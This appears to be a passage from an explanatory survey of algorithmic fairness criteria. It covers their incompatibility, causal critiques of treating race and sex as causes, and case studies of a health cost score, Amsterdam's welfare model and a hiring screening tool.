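A combination of criteria counts as possible here only if, for some range of unequal base rates, it leaves every entry in the table of predictions and outcomes free to vary. This excludes the case of a lender that never makes a false positive. All 21 pairs of the seven criteria are possible, but only five of the 35 sets of three are, and no set of four is. Seven of the pairs do not belong to any possible set of three. These pairs and the five sets of three make up the twelve possible sets to which no further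 criterion can be added.

| Possible set of three | What it implies when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity, equal false negative rates, equal false positive rates | Predictions have no connection with outcomes |
| Equal false negative rates, equal false positive rates, equal accuracy | Both error rates are the same number |
| Equal false negative rates, predictive parity, treatment equality | False positive rates differ in proportion to the odds |
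| Equal false positive rates, equal false omission rates, treatment equality | False negative rates differ in inverse proportion to the odds |
| Predictive parity, equal false omission rates, equal accuracy | Possible only for some base rates |

Some of the sets on the list offer less than they appear to. The set with demographic parity amounts to a lottery, which every member of the college admissions committee would vote against. Treatment equality adds nothing to the sets that contain it, because it follows from the other two criteria in each.

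Combining equal error rates with equal accuracy is more useful. The lender in the earlier example achieved this when it adjusted its decisions to satisfy equalized odds. Both error rates were 27 percent and accuracy was 73 percent for green and blue applicants. The lender approved 55 percent of green applicants and 45 percent of blue ones, which fails demographic parity but passes the four-fifths rule from American employment guidelines, under which no group's selection rate may fall below 80 percent of the highest group's. Defrance and De Bie treat this rule as a relaxed form of demographic parity. The relaxation matters here because exact parity, together with equal error rates, would have forced the lender to approve applicants at random.

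The lender still had to give up predictive parity. A designer can learn from the table of sets that some such loss is unavoidable, but not which loss is least unfair.

### Separating scores from decisions

The theorems apply to a single set of predictions. Stewart and colleagues mention a proposal by Reich and Vijaykumar to require calibration of the scores and equal error rates of the yes-or-no classifications based on them. The lender with 30 applicants likewise kept its scores calibrated after the adjustment, while its decisions satisfied equalized odds.

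This fits Hellman's distinction between what to believe and what to do. But the lender achieved it by treating people with the same score differently. Calibration also doesn't help an official who sees only the final decisions, because an approval is better evidence of repayment for one group than for the other.

With Spanning, the weaker form of calibration mentioned earlier, both requirements still apply to the same predictions. Spanning requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores given to its members. If a quarter of a group will reoffend, for example, Spanning rules out giving every member a score above 0.25, because those scores would overstate the risk from the group as a whole.

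Suppose two groups have three people each, with one positive in the first group and two in the second. If every positive scores 2/3 and every negative scores 1/3, the scores satisfy Spanning and equalized odds. But they are not calibrated, because everyone who scores 2/3 is positive.

Spanning avoids the conflict because it requires very little. Any yes-or-no classifier that predicts both outcomes in every group satisfies it, because every base rate lies between 0 and 1. So does a score that gives one member of a low-risk group 0.1 and everyone else 0.9. Combining Spanning with equalized odds rules out many such abuses, and nobody claims that Spanning alone is enough for fairness. But a judge who reads a score wants to know how likely a new arrest is, and under Spanning the judge can no longer infer that from the score.

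### Comparing matched people

In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang (2023) proposes applying equalized odds and predictive parity to matched groups. Medical researchers who cannot run an experiment often use matching to compare treated patients with untreated patients who are otherwise similar.

Suppose that the lender's score depends only on whether an applicant repaid an earlier loan. Applicants who repaid score 0.8, and the rest score 0.2. Ten green applicants have the higher score and five have the lower, while five blue applicants have the higher score and ten have the lower. An auditor matches the groups by taking five applicants with each score from each group. On average, four of the five with the higher score and one of the five with the lower score repay. Both matched groups then have a base rate of 50 percent, false positive and false negative rates of 20 percent,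 and a PPV of 80 percent. The conflict disappears because it came from the different mix of applicants in each group.

In *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024) tested matching on 8,732 records of Black and white defendants from Broward County. For defendants charged with battery or theft, they equalized the numbers of Black and white defendants in each of 18 categories of sex, age and prior record by deleting records at random or adding duplicates. They measured the violation of equalized odds as the sum of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates.

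| Defendants | Violation of equalized odds, in points | Gap in PPV, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All, unmatched | 42.3 | 5.1 |
| Battery, unmatched | 35.8 | 8.2 |
| Battery, matched by deleting records | 24.5 | 4.5 |
| Theft, unmatched | 29.6 | 3.5 |
| Theft, matched by adding records | 17.1 | 4.0 |

If matching were perfect, COMPAS should be equally unfair by both criteria. Matching brought the two measures closer, but they still differed by 20 points for battery and 13 for theft. Part of this difference may come from the rough categories, which group everyone with two or more prior offenses together. Honenberger and colleagues also warn that deleting or duplicating records can introduce bias. They advise against using the results from two other datasets, which they built from matched pairs, because the defendants differed too much from the original population.

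A more serious problem arises if police profiling gives Black defendants longer records. Matching on prior offenses then compares a Black defendant with a white defendant who may have committed more offenses to get the same record, so the matched figures understate the unfairness.

In the lending example, the lender treats applicants with the same repayment record alike, but among all applicants it still refuses reliable blue applicants three times as often as reliable green ones. A reliable blue applicant may be complaining about having had no chance to build a repayment record, and matching leaves that complaint out. It therefore doesn't resolve the conflict for someone who thinks that unequal error rates matter because of who bears the burden.

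### Choosing a criterion by the source of the bias

Anthis and Veitch suggest choosing among the statistical criteria by asking how the data became biased. They prove that counterfactual fairness coincides with a different criterion in each of three settings.

**Measurement error.** Race affects whether police and prosecutors record a crime but not whether a person commits one. A counterfactually fair prediction uses only features that race does not affect. These features have the same distribution in every group, so the prediction satisfies demographic parity.

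**Selection on the outcome.** Whether a person appears in the data may depend on both their protected trait and their outcome. Suppose 10 percent of rich and poor patients alike have a disease. A hospital tests all of its 1,000 rich patients, but only 80 percent of the sick and 20 percent of the healthy among its 1,000 poor patients. In its records, 100 of 1,000 rich patients and 80 of 260 poor ones are sick, so the disease appears three times as common among the poor. A symptom-based prediction that flags 90 percent of the sick and 20 percent of the healthy does so in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. But in the records, 67 percent of the flagged poor patients are sick, compared with 33 percent of the flagged rich ones.

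**Selection on the predictors** occurs when, for example, a bank has data only on its own customers, who chose it partly because of their finances and their protected trait. Customers with the same finances still repay at the same rate regardless of group. The matching criterion in this case is calibration, which Anthis and Veitch state for yes-or-no predictions.

They tested this on census records of American adults, adding an artificial protected trait and each kind of bias in turn. The table gives the gap between groups for a counterfactually fair predictor.

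| Bias added to the data | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The expected criterion held in each case and the other two failed. The fair predictor also did well on data without the added bias. With measurement error, it was less accurate than an ordinary predictor on the biased records (77 against 83 percent) but more accurate on the unbiased ones (82 against 80 percent). For the two kinds of selection, Anthis and Veitch prove that the best counterfactually fair predictor is also the most accurate one for the unbiased population. For selection on the outcome, this also requires the outcome to be equally common in both sets of data. In such cases, fairness appears to reduce accuracy because the algorithm is tested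 on biased data.

This gives an auditor a principled reason to prefer one criterion, but it assumes that the association between the trait and the outcome is "purely spurious", meaning that the trait does not affect the outcome in any way. This strong assumption excludes many of the cases that worry people most. It also excludes the lender whose blue applicants default because of prejudiced employers, which is why the result doesn't contradict Beigang's theorem.

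Real data may also contain more than one bias. Arrest records can understate white defendants' crimes, and a court learns who reoffends after release only from the defendants it released. When such biases are combined, the three equivalences may all fail. Inferring counterfactual fairness from the right statistical test also requires the assumption of faithfulness. For example, a lender that met demographic parity by approving blue applicants by lottery would pass the test in the first setting, even though changing an applicant's color would change their chance of a loan.

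### From demographic parity to predictive parity

Plečko and Bareinboim try to reconcile demographic parity with predictive parity, which they define broadly enough to include calibration. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of the protected trait. Predictive parity requires that the trait add no information about the outcome once the prediction is known. Both can hold only if the trait and the outcome are themselves independent. An algorithm that learned the true probabilities from all the relevant features would satisfy predictive parity automatically.

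Plečko and Bareinboim treat statistical parity and predictive parity as the ends of a spectrum. A predictor's place on it depends on which parts of the gap between groups the business necessity set permits.

Their analysis of the Broward County data divides the gap between non-white and white defendants into parts, in percentage points:

| Part of the gap | In reoffending | In Northpointe's predictions |
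|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 6 |
| Indirect, through juvenile offenses, prior offenses and the charge | 5 | 8 |
| Spurious, through age and sex | 3 | 4 |

Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a court that permits only the part of the racial disparity due to age and sex. Northpointe's predictions fail this standard because they contain direct and indirect effects of race. Plečko and Bareinboim built a predictor that meets it, with both effects close to zero. But the 6 points they label as a direct effect may be misleading, because their causal graph, like Nabi and Shpitser's, leaves out the answers about work, housing and family that COMPAS also uses.

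They then built predictors for four choices of the set. The predictions came closest to demographic parity and furthest from predictive parity when nothing was permitted. Permitting both the indirect and the spurious parts had the opposite effect and gave the most accurate predictions. Including age and sex in the set made little difference.

The spectrum is useful because it lets people argue about prior offenses or age one at a time, instead of choosing between two formulas. But no point on it satisfies both criteria. A court has to accept either that more non-white defendants will get high scores, if it permits the effect of prior offenses, or that non-white defendants will be arrested again more often than white defendants with the same score, if it forbids that effect.

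## Whether race and sex can be treated as causes

To say how much of a gap race caused, one must first say what it would mean for a person's race to be different. Every causal criterion supposes that one can change a protected trait while holding something else fixed. Counterfactual fairness holds fixed the background variables that the trait does not influence, and a test for direct discrimination at Berkeley holds fixed the applicant's choice of department. According to an essay in Phenomenal World (2019), Judea Pearl supports this approach by citing a court, which said that the central question in employment discrimination is whether the employer would have done the same thing if the worker's race had been different and everything else had been the same. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) describes the view that the court's statement is conceptually mistaken because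 it treats race as if it were only skin type.

The older objection to treating race and sex as causes was practical. The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland used the slogan "no causation without manipulation", and researchers cannot assign people a race as they assign them a drug. Pearl and others reply that a change can have a definite meaning even if nobody can carry it out. Recent critics deny that changing a person's race or sex has a definite meaning.

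### What an arrow from sex assumes

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct their objection at the usual graph of the Berkeley admissions. One can write it as two equations,

D = f(A) and R = g(A, D),

where A is the applicant's sex, D the department and R the result. Causal modelers assume modularity, which means that each equation describes a separate mechanism and one can alter either without disturbing the other. An analyst can then imagine that everybody applied to mathematics, and compare the results for forms marked "man" and forms marked "woman".

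Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex and its supposed effects are separate in this way. They call math "a male-y thing" because more men than women apply to study it and people associate it with men. In their view, such patterns are part of what it is to be a man or a woman in our society. Philosophers call this kind of link constitutive. A causal link joins two things that exist independently, one before the other, as when a thrown rock breaks a window. A constitutive link holds at a single moment and makes something what it is, as two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom make up a water molecule. If being steered away from math is part of what it is to be a woman, then an arrow from sex to department misrepresents a constitutive link as a causal one.

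They compare sex with religion. Suppose a causal diagram has arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the Pope is infallible. Modularity would imply, absurdly, that one could replace Mass with Saturday services at a Jewish temple for every Catholic without changing the meaning of "Catholic" or its other effects. One Catholic can stop going to Mass and still be a Catholic, but only because the religion as a whole keeps its practices.

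A hypothetical example shows what modularity contributes to a calculation. Suppose the mathematics department admits 50 percent of men and 40 percent of equally good women, while history admits 50 percent of both. If a fifth of women apply to mathematics and the rest to history, the bias lowers women's overall admission rate by 2 percentage points. If four fifths applied to mathematics, as men do, the equations imply that the bias would lower it by 8 points. This assumes that the bias would stay the same, but if most women applied to mathematics, people might stop thinking of it as a male subject, and the bias might disappear.

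Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also question the moral importance of the direct arrow from sex to admission. Imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it is a different wrong from sex discrimination, because earlobes have no social meaning. They would gain a social meaning if teachers everywhere steered people with attached earlobes toward the humanities. So the patterns that the graph treats as effects of sex are what make acting on sex objectionable, and separating direct from indirect effects matters little morally. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would instead draw constitutive diagrams, which show the social facts that make up a category, and ask how the category's meaning would change if those facts changed.

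This objection is strong against predictions about a society organized differently from ours, but weaker against tests of single applications. Changing the sex on one form doesn't change the association of mathematics with men, so a difference in the result shows how the committee treats women in the world as it is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can make such a change, but deny that it isolates an effect of sex from the associations of mathematics. A woman whom the committee rejected because of those associations can still object to her treatment, even if the two can't be separated.

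The same link can be constitutive for a society and causal for a person. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann allow that John may be Catholic because his parents raised him that way. Similarly, a teacher's advice to a girl at 15 may cause her to choose history at 21, even if such advice is part of what it is to be a woman in her society. A modeler could draw an arrow from the advice to her choice. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also leave open how to decide which patterns are constitutive, and they don't explain how to derive a rule for an algorithm from a constitutive diagram.

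### Race and its signs

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, had already made a similar case about race and the law. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy wore white makeup to see how New Yorkers treated a white man. Kohler-Hausmann grants that such swaps are possible, but objects that they reduce race to its signs, such as skin color or a name. On a constructivist theory, racial categories are the product of slavery, colonization, segregation and other social practices, and the signs matter because of that history. These signs also affect how people interpret everything else about a person. A police officer may see a hoodie as a threat on a Black teenager and as ordinary clothing on a white one. So two people who differ "only" in race are not alike in the other respects that matter.

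Kohler-Hausmann also calls discrimination a thick ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. To call an action discriminatory, one needs an account of the social meanings that make up race and a moral theory of fair treatment in light of them. An effect of race is therefore not enough to show discrimination. If a college advertises more in Black neighborhoods, people may agree about the effect of race on who sees the advertisements and still disagree about whether this is discrimination. But an effect still seems ordinarily necessary, since an employer who could show that race made no difference to a decision would have a good defense.

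The wish for an objective marker of race has affected court rulings. In 2015 a federal judge excluded a study of traffic violations in Alamance County, North Carolina, because it relied on two observers' judgments of which drivers looked Hispanic. The judge then ruled that the Justice Department had failed to prove discrimination by the sheriff.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply the objection to algorithms. They consider three views of race. Biological essentialists define races by inherited physical features, a view science has discredited. Skeptics say races do not exist, which leaves nothing to vary. Constructivists say social hierarchies created races. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that only the essentialist view clearly fits counterfactual fairness, because it treats race as an attribute that can be changed like any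 other.

They also raise a problem about what such claims mean. Whether Nora would have been admitted had she not been Latina depends on which imagined worlds count as most similar to the actual one. One could keep her school, address and family income and change only how officials classify her, or one could change her family's history and let that alter everything it would have affected. Pearl answers that people share a mental model of how the world works, which they use to decide what to keep the same. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people's models differ with their place in society.

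Counterfactual fairness recalculates whatever the changed trait influences, which is why Ana's car became less red when her race changed. They are therefore partly wrong to say that it keeps everything else about a person the same. But somebody still has to decide what race influences, and they are right to want that decision in the open. They list ten matters for designers to settle, including what the designers take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and what they lose by turning it into a single variable.

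In *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, Hu (2024) asks when an algorithm's decision based on a factor correlated with race is a decision based on race. Hu argues that we can answer this with a constructivist theory of race, but not by distinguishing among race's causal effects. The theory might imply that living in a segregated neighborhood is part of what it is to be Black in some cities. A lender that used ZIP codes there would then be acting on race itself, and the dispute over what makes something a proxy would not arise. But income, schooling and arrest records could also be part of what it is to be Black, so the lender would be basing nearly all its decisions on race. It would then need a moral theory to determine which of them were wrong.

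### Varying the signals of race

Some researchers avoid the question of what race is by studying how decision-makers perceive it. The statisticians Greiner and Rubin, for example, proposed treating the perception of race as the cause. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, thinks this is close to the truth but creates needless difficulties. One can detect discrimination by a company without knowing who was on the hiring committee or when they noticed an applicant's race. Perception also cannot replace race throughout a causal graph, because the present employer's perception does not explain how earlier discrimination left an applicant without qualifications.

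Weinberger starts instead from experiments in which researchers send employers similar applications under names typical of Black or white people. The researchers change the name, which matters only because employers take it as information about race. Weinberger calls this signal manipulation. It differs from an ordinary intervention, which cuts a variable off from its usual causes. If employers knew that a researcher had assigned the names at random, they would learn nothing about race from them.

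A constructivist can accept such tests, because a name can carry information about race whatever race is. But causal analysis alone cannot show that something counts as a signal of race. If a name also suggests that the applicant is poor, a researcher has to argue that the employer's reaction to it still counts as racial discrimination.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, likewise say that empirical tests of discrimination are neither impossible nor misguided. They argue that every such test depends on a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment, and they complain that studies of race perception rarely state or defend either. The critics and Weinberger therefore hold fairly similar views on single decisions.

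This approach leaves only the criteria that concern the moment of decision. One can still test for a direct effect of sex by changing the sex on an application form. One can also apply Kilbertus and colleagues' ban on proxy discrimination when the proxy is a signal such as a name. But the approach does not help with counterfactual fairness, which depends on the effect of race on test scores, neighborhoods and much else over a lifetime. Nor does it help with path-specific criteria that depend on the effect of race on a mediator.

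Weinberger limits the proposal to cases where people or institutions detect someone's race, and sets aside cases such as redlining. That leaves out much of algorithmic fairness. COMPAS, for example, does not take race as an input, so an auditor applying the proposal would first have to decide which answers about work, housing and family count as signals of race.

### Race as a bundle of components

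Sen and Wasow treat race as a cluster of components that researchers can vary separately. These might include skin color, dialect and neighborhood. A lender could then ask how living in another neighborhood would affect an applicant's score, without asking how being another race would affect it.

This reply preserves the ban on proxy discrimination and the path-specific criteria for routes that start from a component. In the earlier lending example, living in a neighborhood with few banks lowered an applicant's credit score by 30 points, and being Black lowered it by 40 points through other routes. On this view, the 30-point effect makes sense, but the 40-point effect does not until someone specifies which components produce it. Counterfactual fairness becomes a list of requirements, one for each component, and an algorithm may meet some but not others.

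A constructivist will answer that the components work together. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that being Catholic has its effects because Catholic beliefs and practices come as a bundle, and the same may be true of race. An employer's reaction to a dialect may depend on the speaker's skin color, so the components' separate effects need not add up to the effect of race. Researchers therefore have good reason to vary components in combination as well as one at a time. But some components, such as a family's history of exclusion, are hard to vary, and a test that leaves them out will understate the effect of race.

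### Saying which change is meant

A more pragmatic defense is that a causal model only has to be useful for answering a stated question. Weinberger points out that the trouble with race is often that there are too many possible interventions, not too few. One could imagine changing a fetus's genes, a person's appearance, how an employer sees the person, or whether the person lives in a society with racial disparities, and each change would have different effects. Someone who was turned down for a job last week is presumably not asking what would have happened had she lived her whole life as a member of another race, since in that life she might never have applied. Researchers should therefore say which change they mean. Kusner and colleagues similarly treated a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes.

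Every causal criterion can still be used on these terms, but each then comes with a condition that published models don't always meet. In the law-school experiment, changing a student's race could mean changing only how teachers saw the student, or also changing the parents' wealth and the schools nearby. Fair K relied on the assumption that a student's knowledge was independent of race. That assumption is more plausible if only teachers' perceptions change, since better schools presumably add to what students know.

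Researchers must also argue that the change they state is the right one for detecting discrimination, as Weinberger says. Path-specific criteria can include effects that run through segregated housing or schools, so they may seem well suited to a constructivist. But they still begin by switching race between Black and white at the top of a graph, as Phenomenal World observes.

### Two graphs for the same records

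People who agree on what it means to change a trait may still not know what effect the change would have. Suppose an employer's algorithm selects applicants for interview if they attended a well-funded school, and the protected trait is religion, which raises fewer puzzles than race because people can convert.

| | Well-funded school, interviewed | Other school, rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 200 applicants of the majority religion | 140 | 60 |
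| 200 applicants of the minority religion | 60 | 140 |

One explanation is that well-funded schools prefer children of the majority religion:

religion → school → interview

If the minority applicants had belonged to the majority religion, 70 percent of them, rather than 30 percent, would have attended well-funded schools. The employer would have interviewed 140 of them instead of 60. The algorithm therefore violates counterfactual fairness, because at least 80 of the 140 minority applicants the employer actually rejected would have been interviewed.

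Another explanation is that schools ignore religion, but the north of the country has more majority families and better schools:

religion ← region → school → interview

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants of the majority religion | 150 | 50 |
| Applicants of the minority religion | 50 | 150 |
| Share at well-funded schools, for either religion | 90% | 10% |

This produces 135 + 5 = 140 majority applicants and 45 + 15 = 60 minority applicants from well-funded schools, as in the records. But changing an applicant's religion would not change their region or school, so it would not change the decision, and the same algorithm is now counterfactually fair.

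No statistical test on the employer's records can distinguish the two graphs, because both predict the same number of people in every cell. The employer could ask applicants where they grew up. If the second graph is correct, applicants from the same region will have attended well-funded schools at the same rate whatever their religion. If the rates differ, religion may be affecting their schooling, or another unrecorded factor may be responsible.

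As with the parents' savings in the lending example, a verdict of "fair" under the second graph does not rule out earlier discrimination. The government may have neglected southern schools because of the religion of most people there.

### What sensitivity analysis can and cannot do

Region is an unmeasured confounder here, meaning an unrecorded factor that influences both the trait and the result. *The Fairness Field Guide* explains that researchers mark such confounders with a dashed two-headed arrow. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change a conclusion.

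The employer's records contain a gap of 40 percentage points in attendance at well-funded schools. Let g be the difference between the religions in the share of people who have the hidden factor, such as growing up in the north. Let d be the amount by which the factor raises a person's chance of attending a well-funded school, and suppose that d is the same for both religions. Then

40 points = effect of religion + g × d.

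| Difference between religions, g | Effect of the factor, d | Part of the gap it explains | Effect of religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 30 points | 3 points | 37 points |
| 30 points | 50 points | 15 points | 25 points |
| 50 points | 80 points | 40 points | 0 |
| 60 points | 80 points | 48 points | −8 points |

The third row corresponds to the north and south in the example. In the last row, schools favor the minority religion, and only geography hides this.

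The calculation lets people check a worry about missing data. An employer who blames geography has to argue that the regions differ by about the amount in the third row. If census and school records showed that all the hidden factors together could not exceed the values in the second row, religion would account for at least 25 points.

But the employer's records do not contain g or d, so the analyst has to get plausible values from elsewhere. The analysis also covers only the kind of error built into it, so varying g and d does not help if the records misstate which schools were well funded. It cannot show whether an employer may fairly rely on schooling, or whether "the effect of religion" has a clear meaning.

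Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, distinguish doubt about a hidden factor from doubt about the direction of a causal arrow, and both from moral disagreement about whether a causal route is acceptable. Better data may reduce the factual doubts but may do nothing to settle the moral disagreement. Zanna and colleagues add that a sensitivity analysis does not establish what an institution is entitled to claim or what it should do.

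### How much authority a causal claim should have

*Causal Humility* is mainly about what happens to uncertain findings after an analyst reports them. An analyst may report that one graph contained no path from race to salary. In a summary for managers, this can become the claim that race does not affect salary. Zanna and colleagues call the weight that institutions give to causal explanations when judging a disparity or assigning responsibility for it "causal authority". They argue that this weight should be proportionate to the evidence.

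To show how much the choice of graph matters, they used three standard search procedures to find causal graphs that fit the same census records of American adults. They then traced the routes from race, sex, age and marital status to salary.

| Search procedure | Routes to salary |
|---|---|
| PC | A direct route from sex, and several indirect ones through variables such as marital status and working hours |
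| GES | A direct route from sex, but none from race |
| FCI | A fully directed route only from marital status; the rest unresolved |

No directed path from a protected trait to salary appeared in all three. An auditor who used only GES might have concluded that race did not affect salary, while one who used only FCI could not have determined whether race or sex did.

The comparison demonstrates that audits can go wrong but does not estimate how often they do. Zanna and colleagues do not claim that the three graphs are equally credible, and they did not test any particular algorithm for fairness. Background knowledge would narrow the choice of graph. A person's salary cannot change their age, so an analyst can discard any graph with an arrow from salary to age. The records also omit inherited wealth and unequal access to good schools, and no search procedure can recover an unrecorded variable.

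Zanna and colleagues set four requirements for institutions that rely on causal claims about fairness:

- They should disclose the assumptions and omissions that could change the conclusion.
- They should let others challenge the claim when a defensible rival model gives a different answer.
- They should accept "unresolved" as a legitimate finding.
- They should match the strength of the claim, and what they do about it, to the evidence.

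They propose keeping these qualifications with a finding in a document called a Causal Card. The card records the claim, the graphs considered, the main assumptions and omissions, how much the result changes between models, and the institution's response. It also labels the claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. The label applies to a single claim rather than a whole graph, because some arrows in a graph may be well supported and others poorly supported.

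For the employer in the example, a card might state that the algorithm selects 70 percent of applicants from one religion and 30 percent from the other for interviews. It would also state that nobody yet knows whether religion affects which school a person attends, and that region is a missing variable. This information would not justify the employer in advertising the algorithm as free of religious discrimination, or a critic in saying that the records prove discrimination.

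The proposal gives sensible guidance on what to claim, but less on what to do while the evidence is unresolved. An employer that profits from the algorithm has a reason to call the evidence unresolved and keep using it. Zanna and colleagues recognize this incentive and say that uncertainty about serious discriminatory harm may justify precaution. But they give no general rule for deciding which rival graphs are plausible enough to count, so an employer could delay by repeatedly proposing new ones. They also have not tested whether managers would read a Causal Card differently from an ordinary audit report.

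## What happened when criteria were applied to working systems

Hospitals, governments and companies usually start using a score without waiting for agreement on a fairness criterion or a causal graph. Researchers and reporters have measured how several of these systems affected different groups.

### A health score that predicted the wrong outcome

American health systems use commercial scores to choose patients for extra help with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used score that predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Black and white patients with the same score had about the same costs, but the Black patients were considerably sicker, because unequal access to care meant that less money was spent on them than on equally sick white patients.

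Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for a white patient and $1,500 for a Black patient. A white patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four both receive $6,000 of care, and a score that predicts $6,000 for each is perfectly calibrated. If the hospital offers help to everyone above $6,500, it accepts white patients with four conditions but turns away Black patients with four.

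Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They also trained new models on the same records to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up about 14 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and about 27 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. An index combining cost and health, which they tested with the original score's manufacturer, reduced their measure of bias by 84 percent.

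This is a clear case of a calibrated score that was unfair, but it gives little support to the rival statistical criteria. Error rates measured against cost would have had the same flaw, since a sick patient with low costs and a low score would count as a correct negative. The researchers found the problem with what was in effect a calibration test, using illness in place of cost. The case is therefore evidence against relying on the recorded outcome, and every criterion that compares predictions with outcomes relies on it.

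### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam built a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, so even an investigation that finds nothing is a burden. In 2025 Lighthouse Reports, a European investigative newsroom, published an analysis of the project. According to the newsroom's *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city handed over its code and documents as soon as the reporters asked, and later ran the reporters' tests on applicants' records.

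The model learned from past investigations. It used 15 features, none of them nationality or sex, and flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56. These are the figures for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
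| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by three of the four measures in the table, and slightly harsher on Dutch applicants by the second. The city chose to equalize the third measure, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the second measure was mainly about efficiency.

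The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group who have done nothing wrong. The figures in the table imply that 53 percent of Dutch applicants and 40 percent of non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating. If both groups had a false positive share of 13.7 percent, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still face a 34 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for an innocent Dutch applicant. Someone who defends equal error rates on behalf of innocent individuals should therefore not be satisfied with the city's criterion.

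To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the records contain 100 people of Western nationality, 40 of them marked as worth investigating, and 100 of non-Western nationality, 60 of them marked. Counting each marked Western case as 1.25 cases and each marked non-Western case as about 0.83 gives both groups 50 marked cases. Counting each unmarked Western case as about 0.83 and each unmarked non-Western case as 1.25 gives both groups 50 unmarked cases. Nationality then no longer predicts being marked in the weighted data, so the trained model is less likely to rely on features that act as proxies for nationality.

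On applications from 2021 and 2022, the original model had wrongly flagged people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people of Western nationality. Reweighting at first made the two rates nearly equal. But the share of flags that were wrong came to differ more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the false positive rate came to differ more between full-time parents and other people. Chouldechova's identity shows that the gaps cannot all be zero when base rates differ, but a more accurate model can narrow several of them at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed.

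The city then used the model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and the share of investigations that found something barely changed. The city shelved the project that November.

The system probably flagged too many people because its threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases were marked as worth investigating, while caseworkers had normally flagged about 7 percent of beneficiaries. The low threshold would not explain the change in the direction of the bias, which nobody has explained.

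An equal false positive share in one set of applicants may not hold in the next, which is a problem for anyone who treats a criterion as a property that engineers can build into an algorithm. The criterion was still useful as a diagnostic, because the city kept measuring during the pilot and stopped the pilot when it saw the results. The city had also come across a causal alternative. Statistics Netherlands' *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making* describes a method that requires the same result when a person's background is switched from non-Western to Western, and Amsterdam responded when the method's developer looked for somewhere to try it.

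### Four million job applications

The company pymetrics sells employers a screening test made up of online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each job, it trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. It recommends applicants who score above 0.5, and employers are likely to reject the rest without looking at them. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained the results of about 4.2 million applications made between 2018 and 2022 by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

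They applied the four-fifths rule, but counted a position as failing only if the gap between a group's selection rate s and the highest group's rate s′ was also too large to put down to chance. For that condition they required

z = (s′ − s)/√[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n + 1/n′)] ≥ 1.96,

where n and n′ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups and p̂ is the selection rate for both together. If a model recommends 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of another, the ratio is 0.75. With 100 applicants in each group, z is 2.1 and the position fails. With 50 in each, z is 1.5 and it passes.

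Over all positions together, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white, 53.3 percent of Asian and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 0.90, so the vendor passes, as its own researchers had reported earlier. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains with an example of warehouse and finance jobs how pooling can hide disparities. With invented numbers:

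| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Pooling the jobs here hides gaps within them, whereas pooling the departments at Berkeley produced a gap that mostly disappeared within them. The warehouse model's leniency toward other Black applicants does not help a Black applicant for the finance job.

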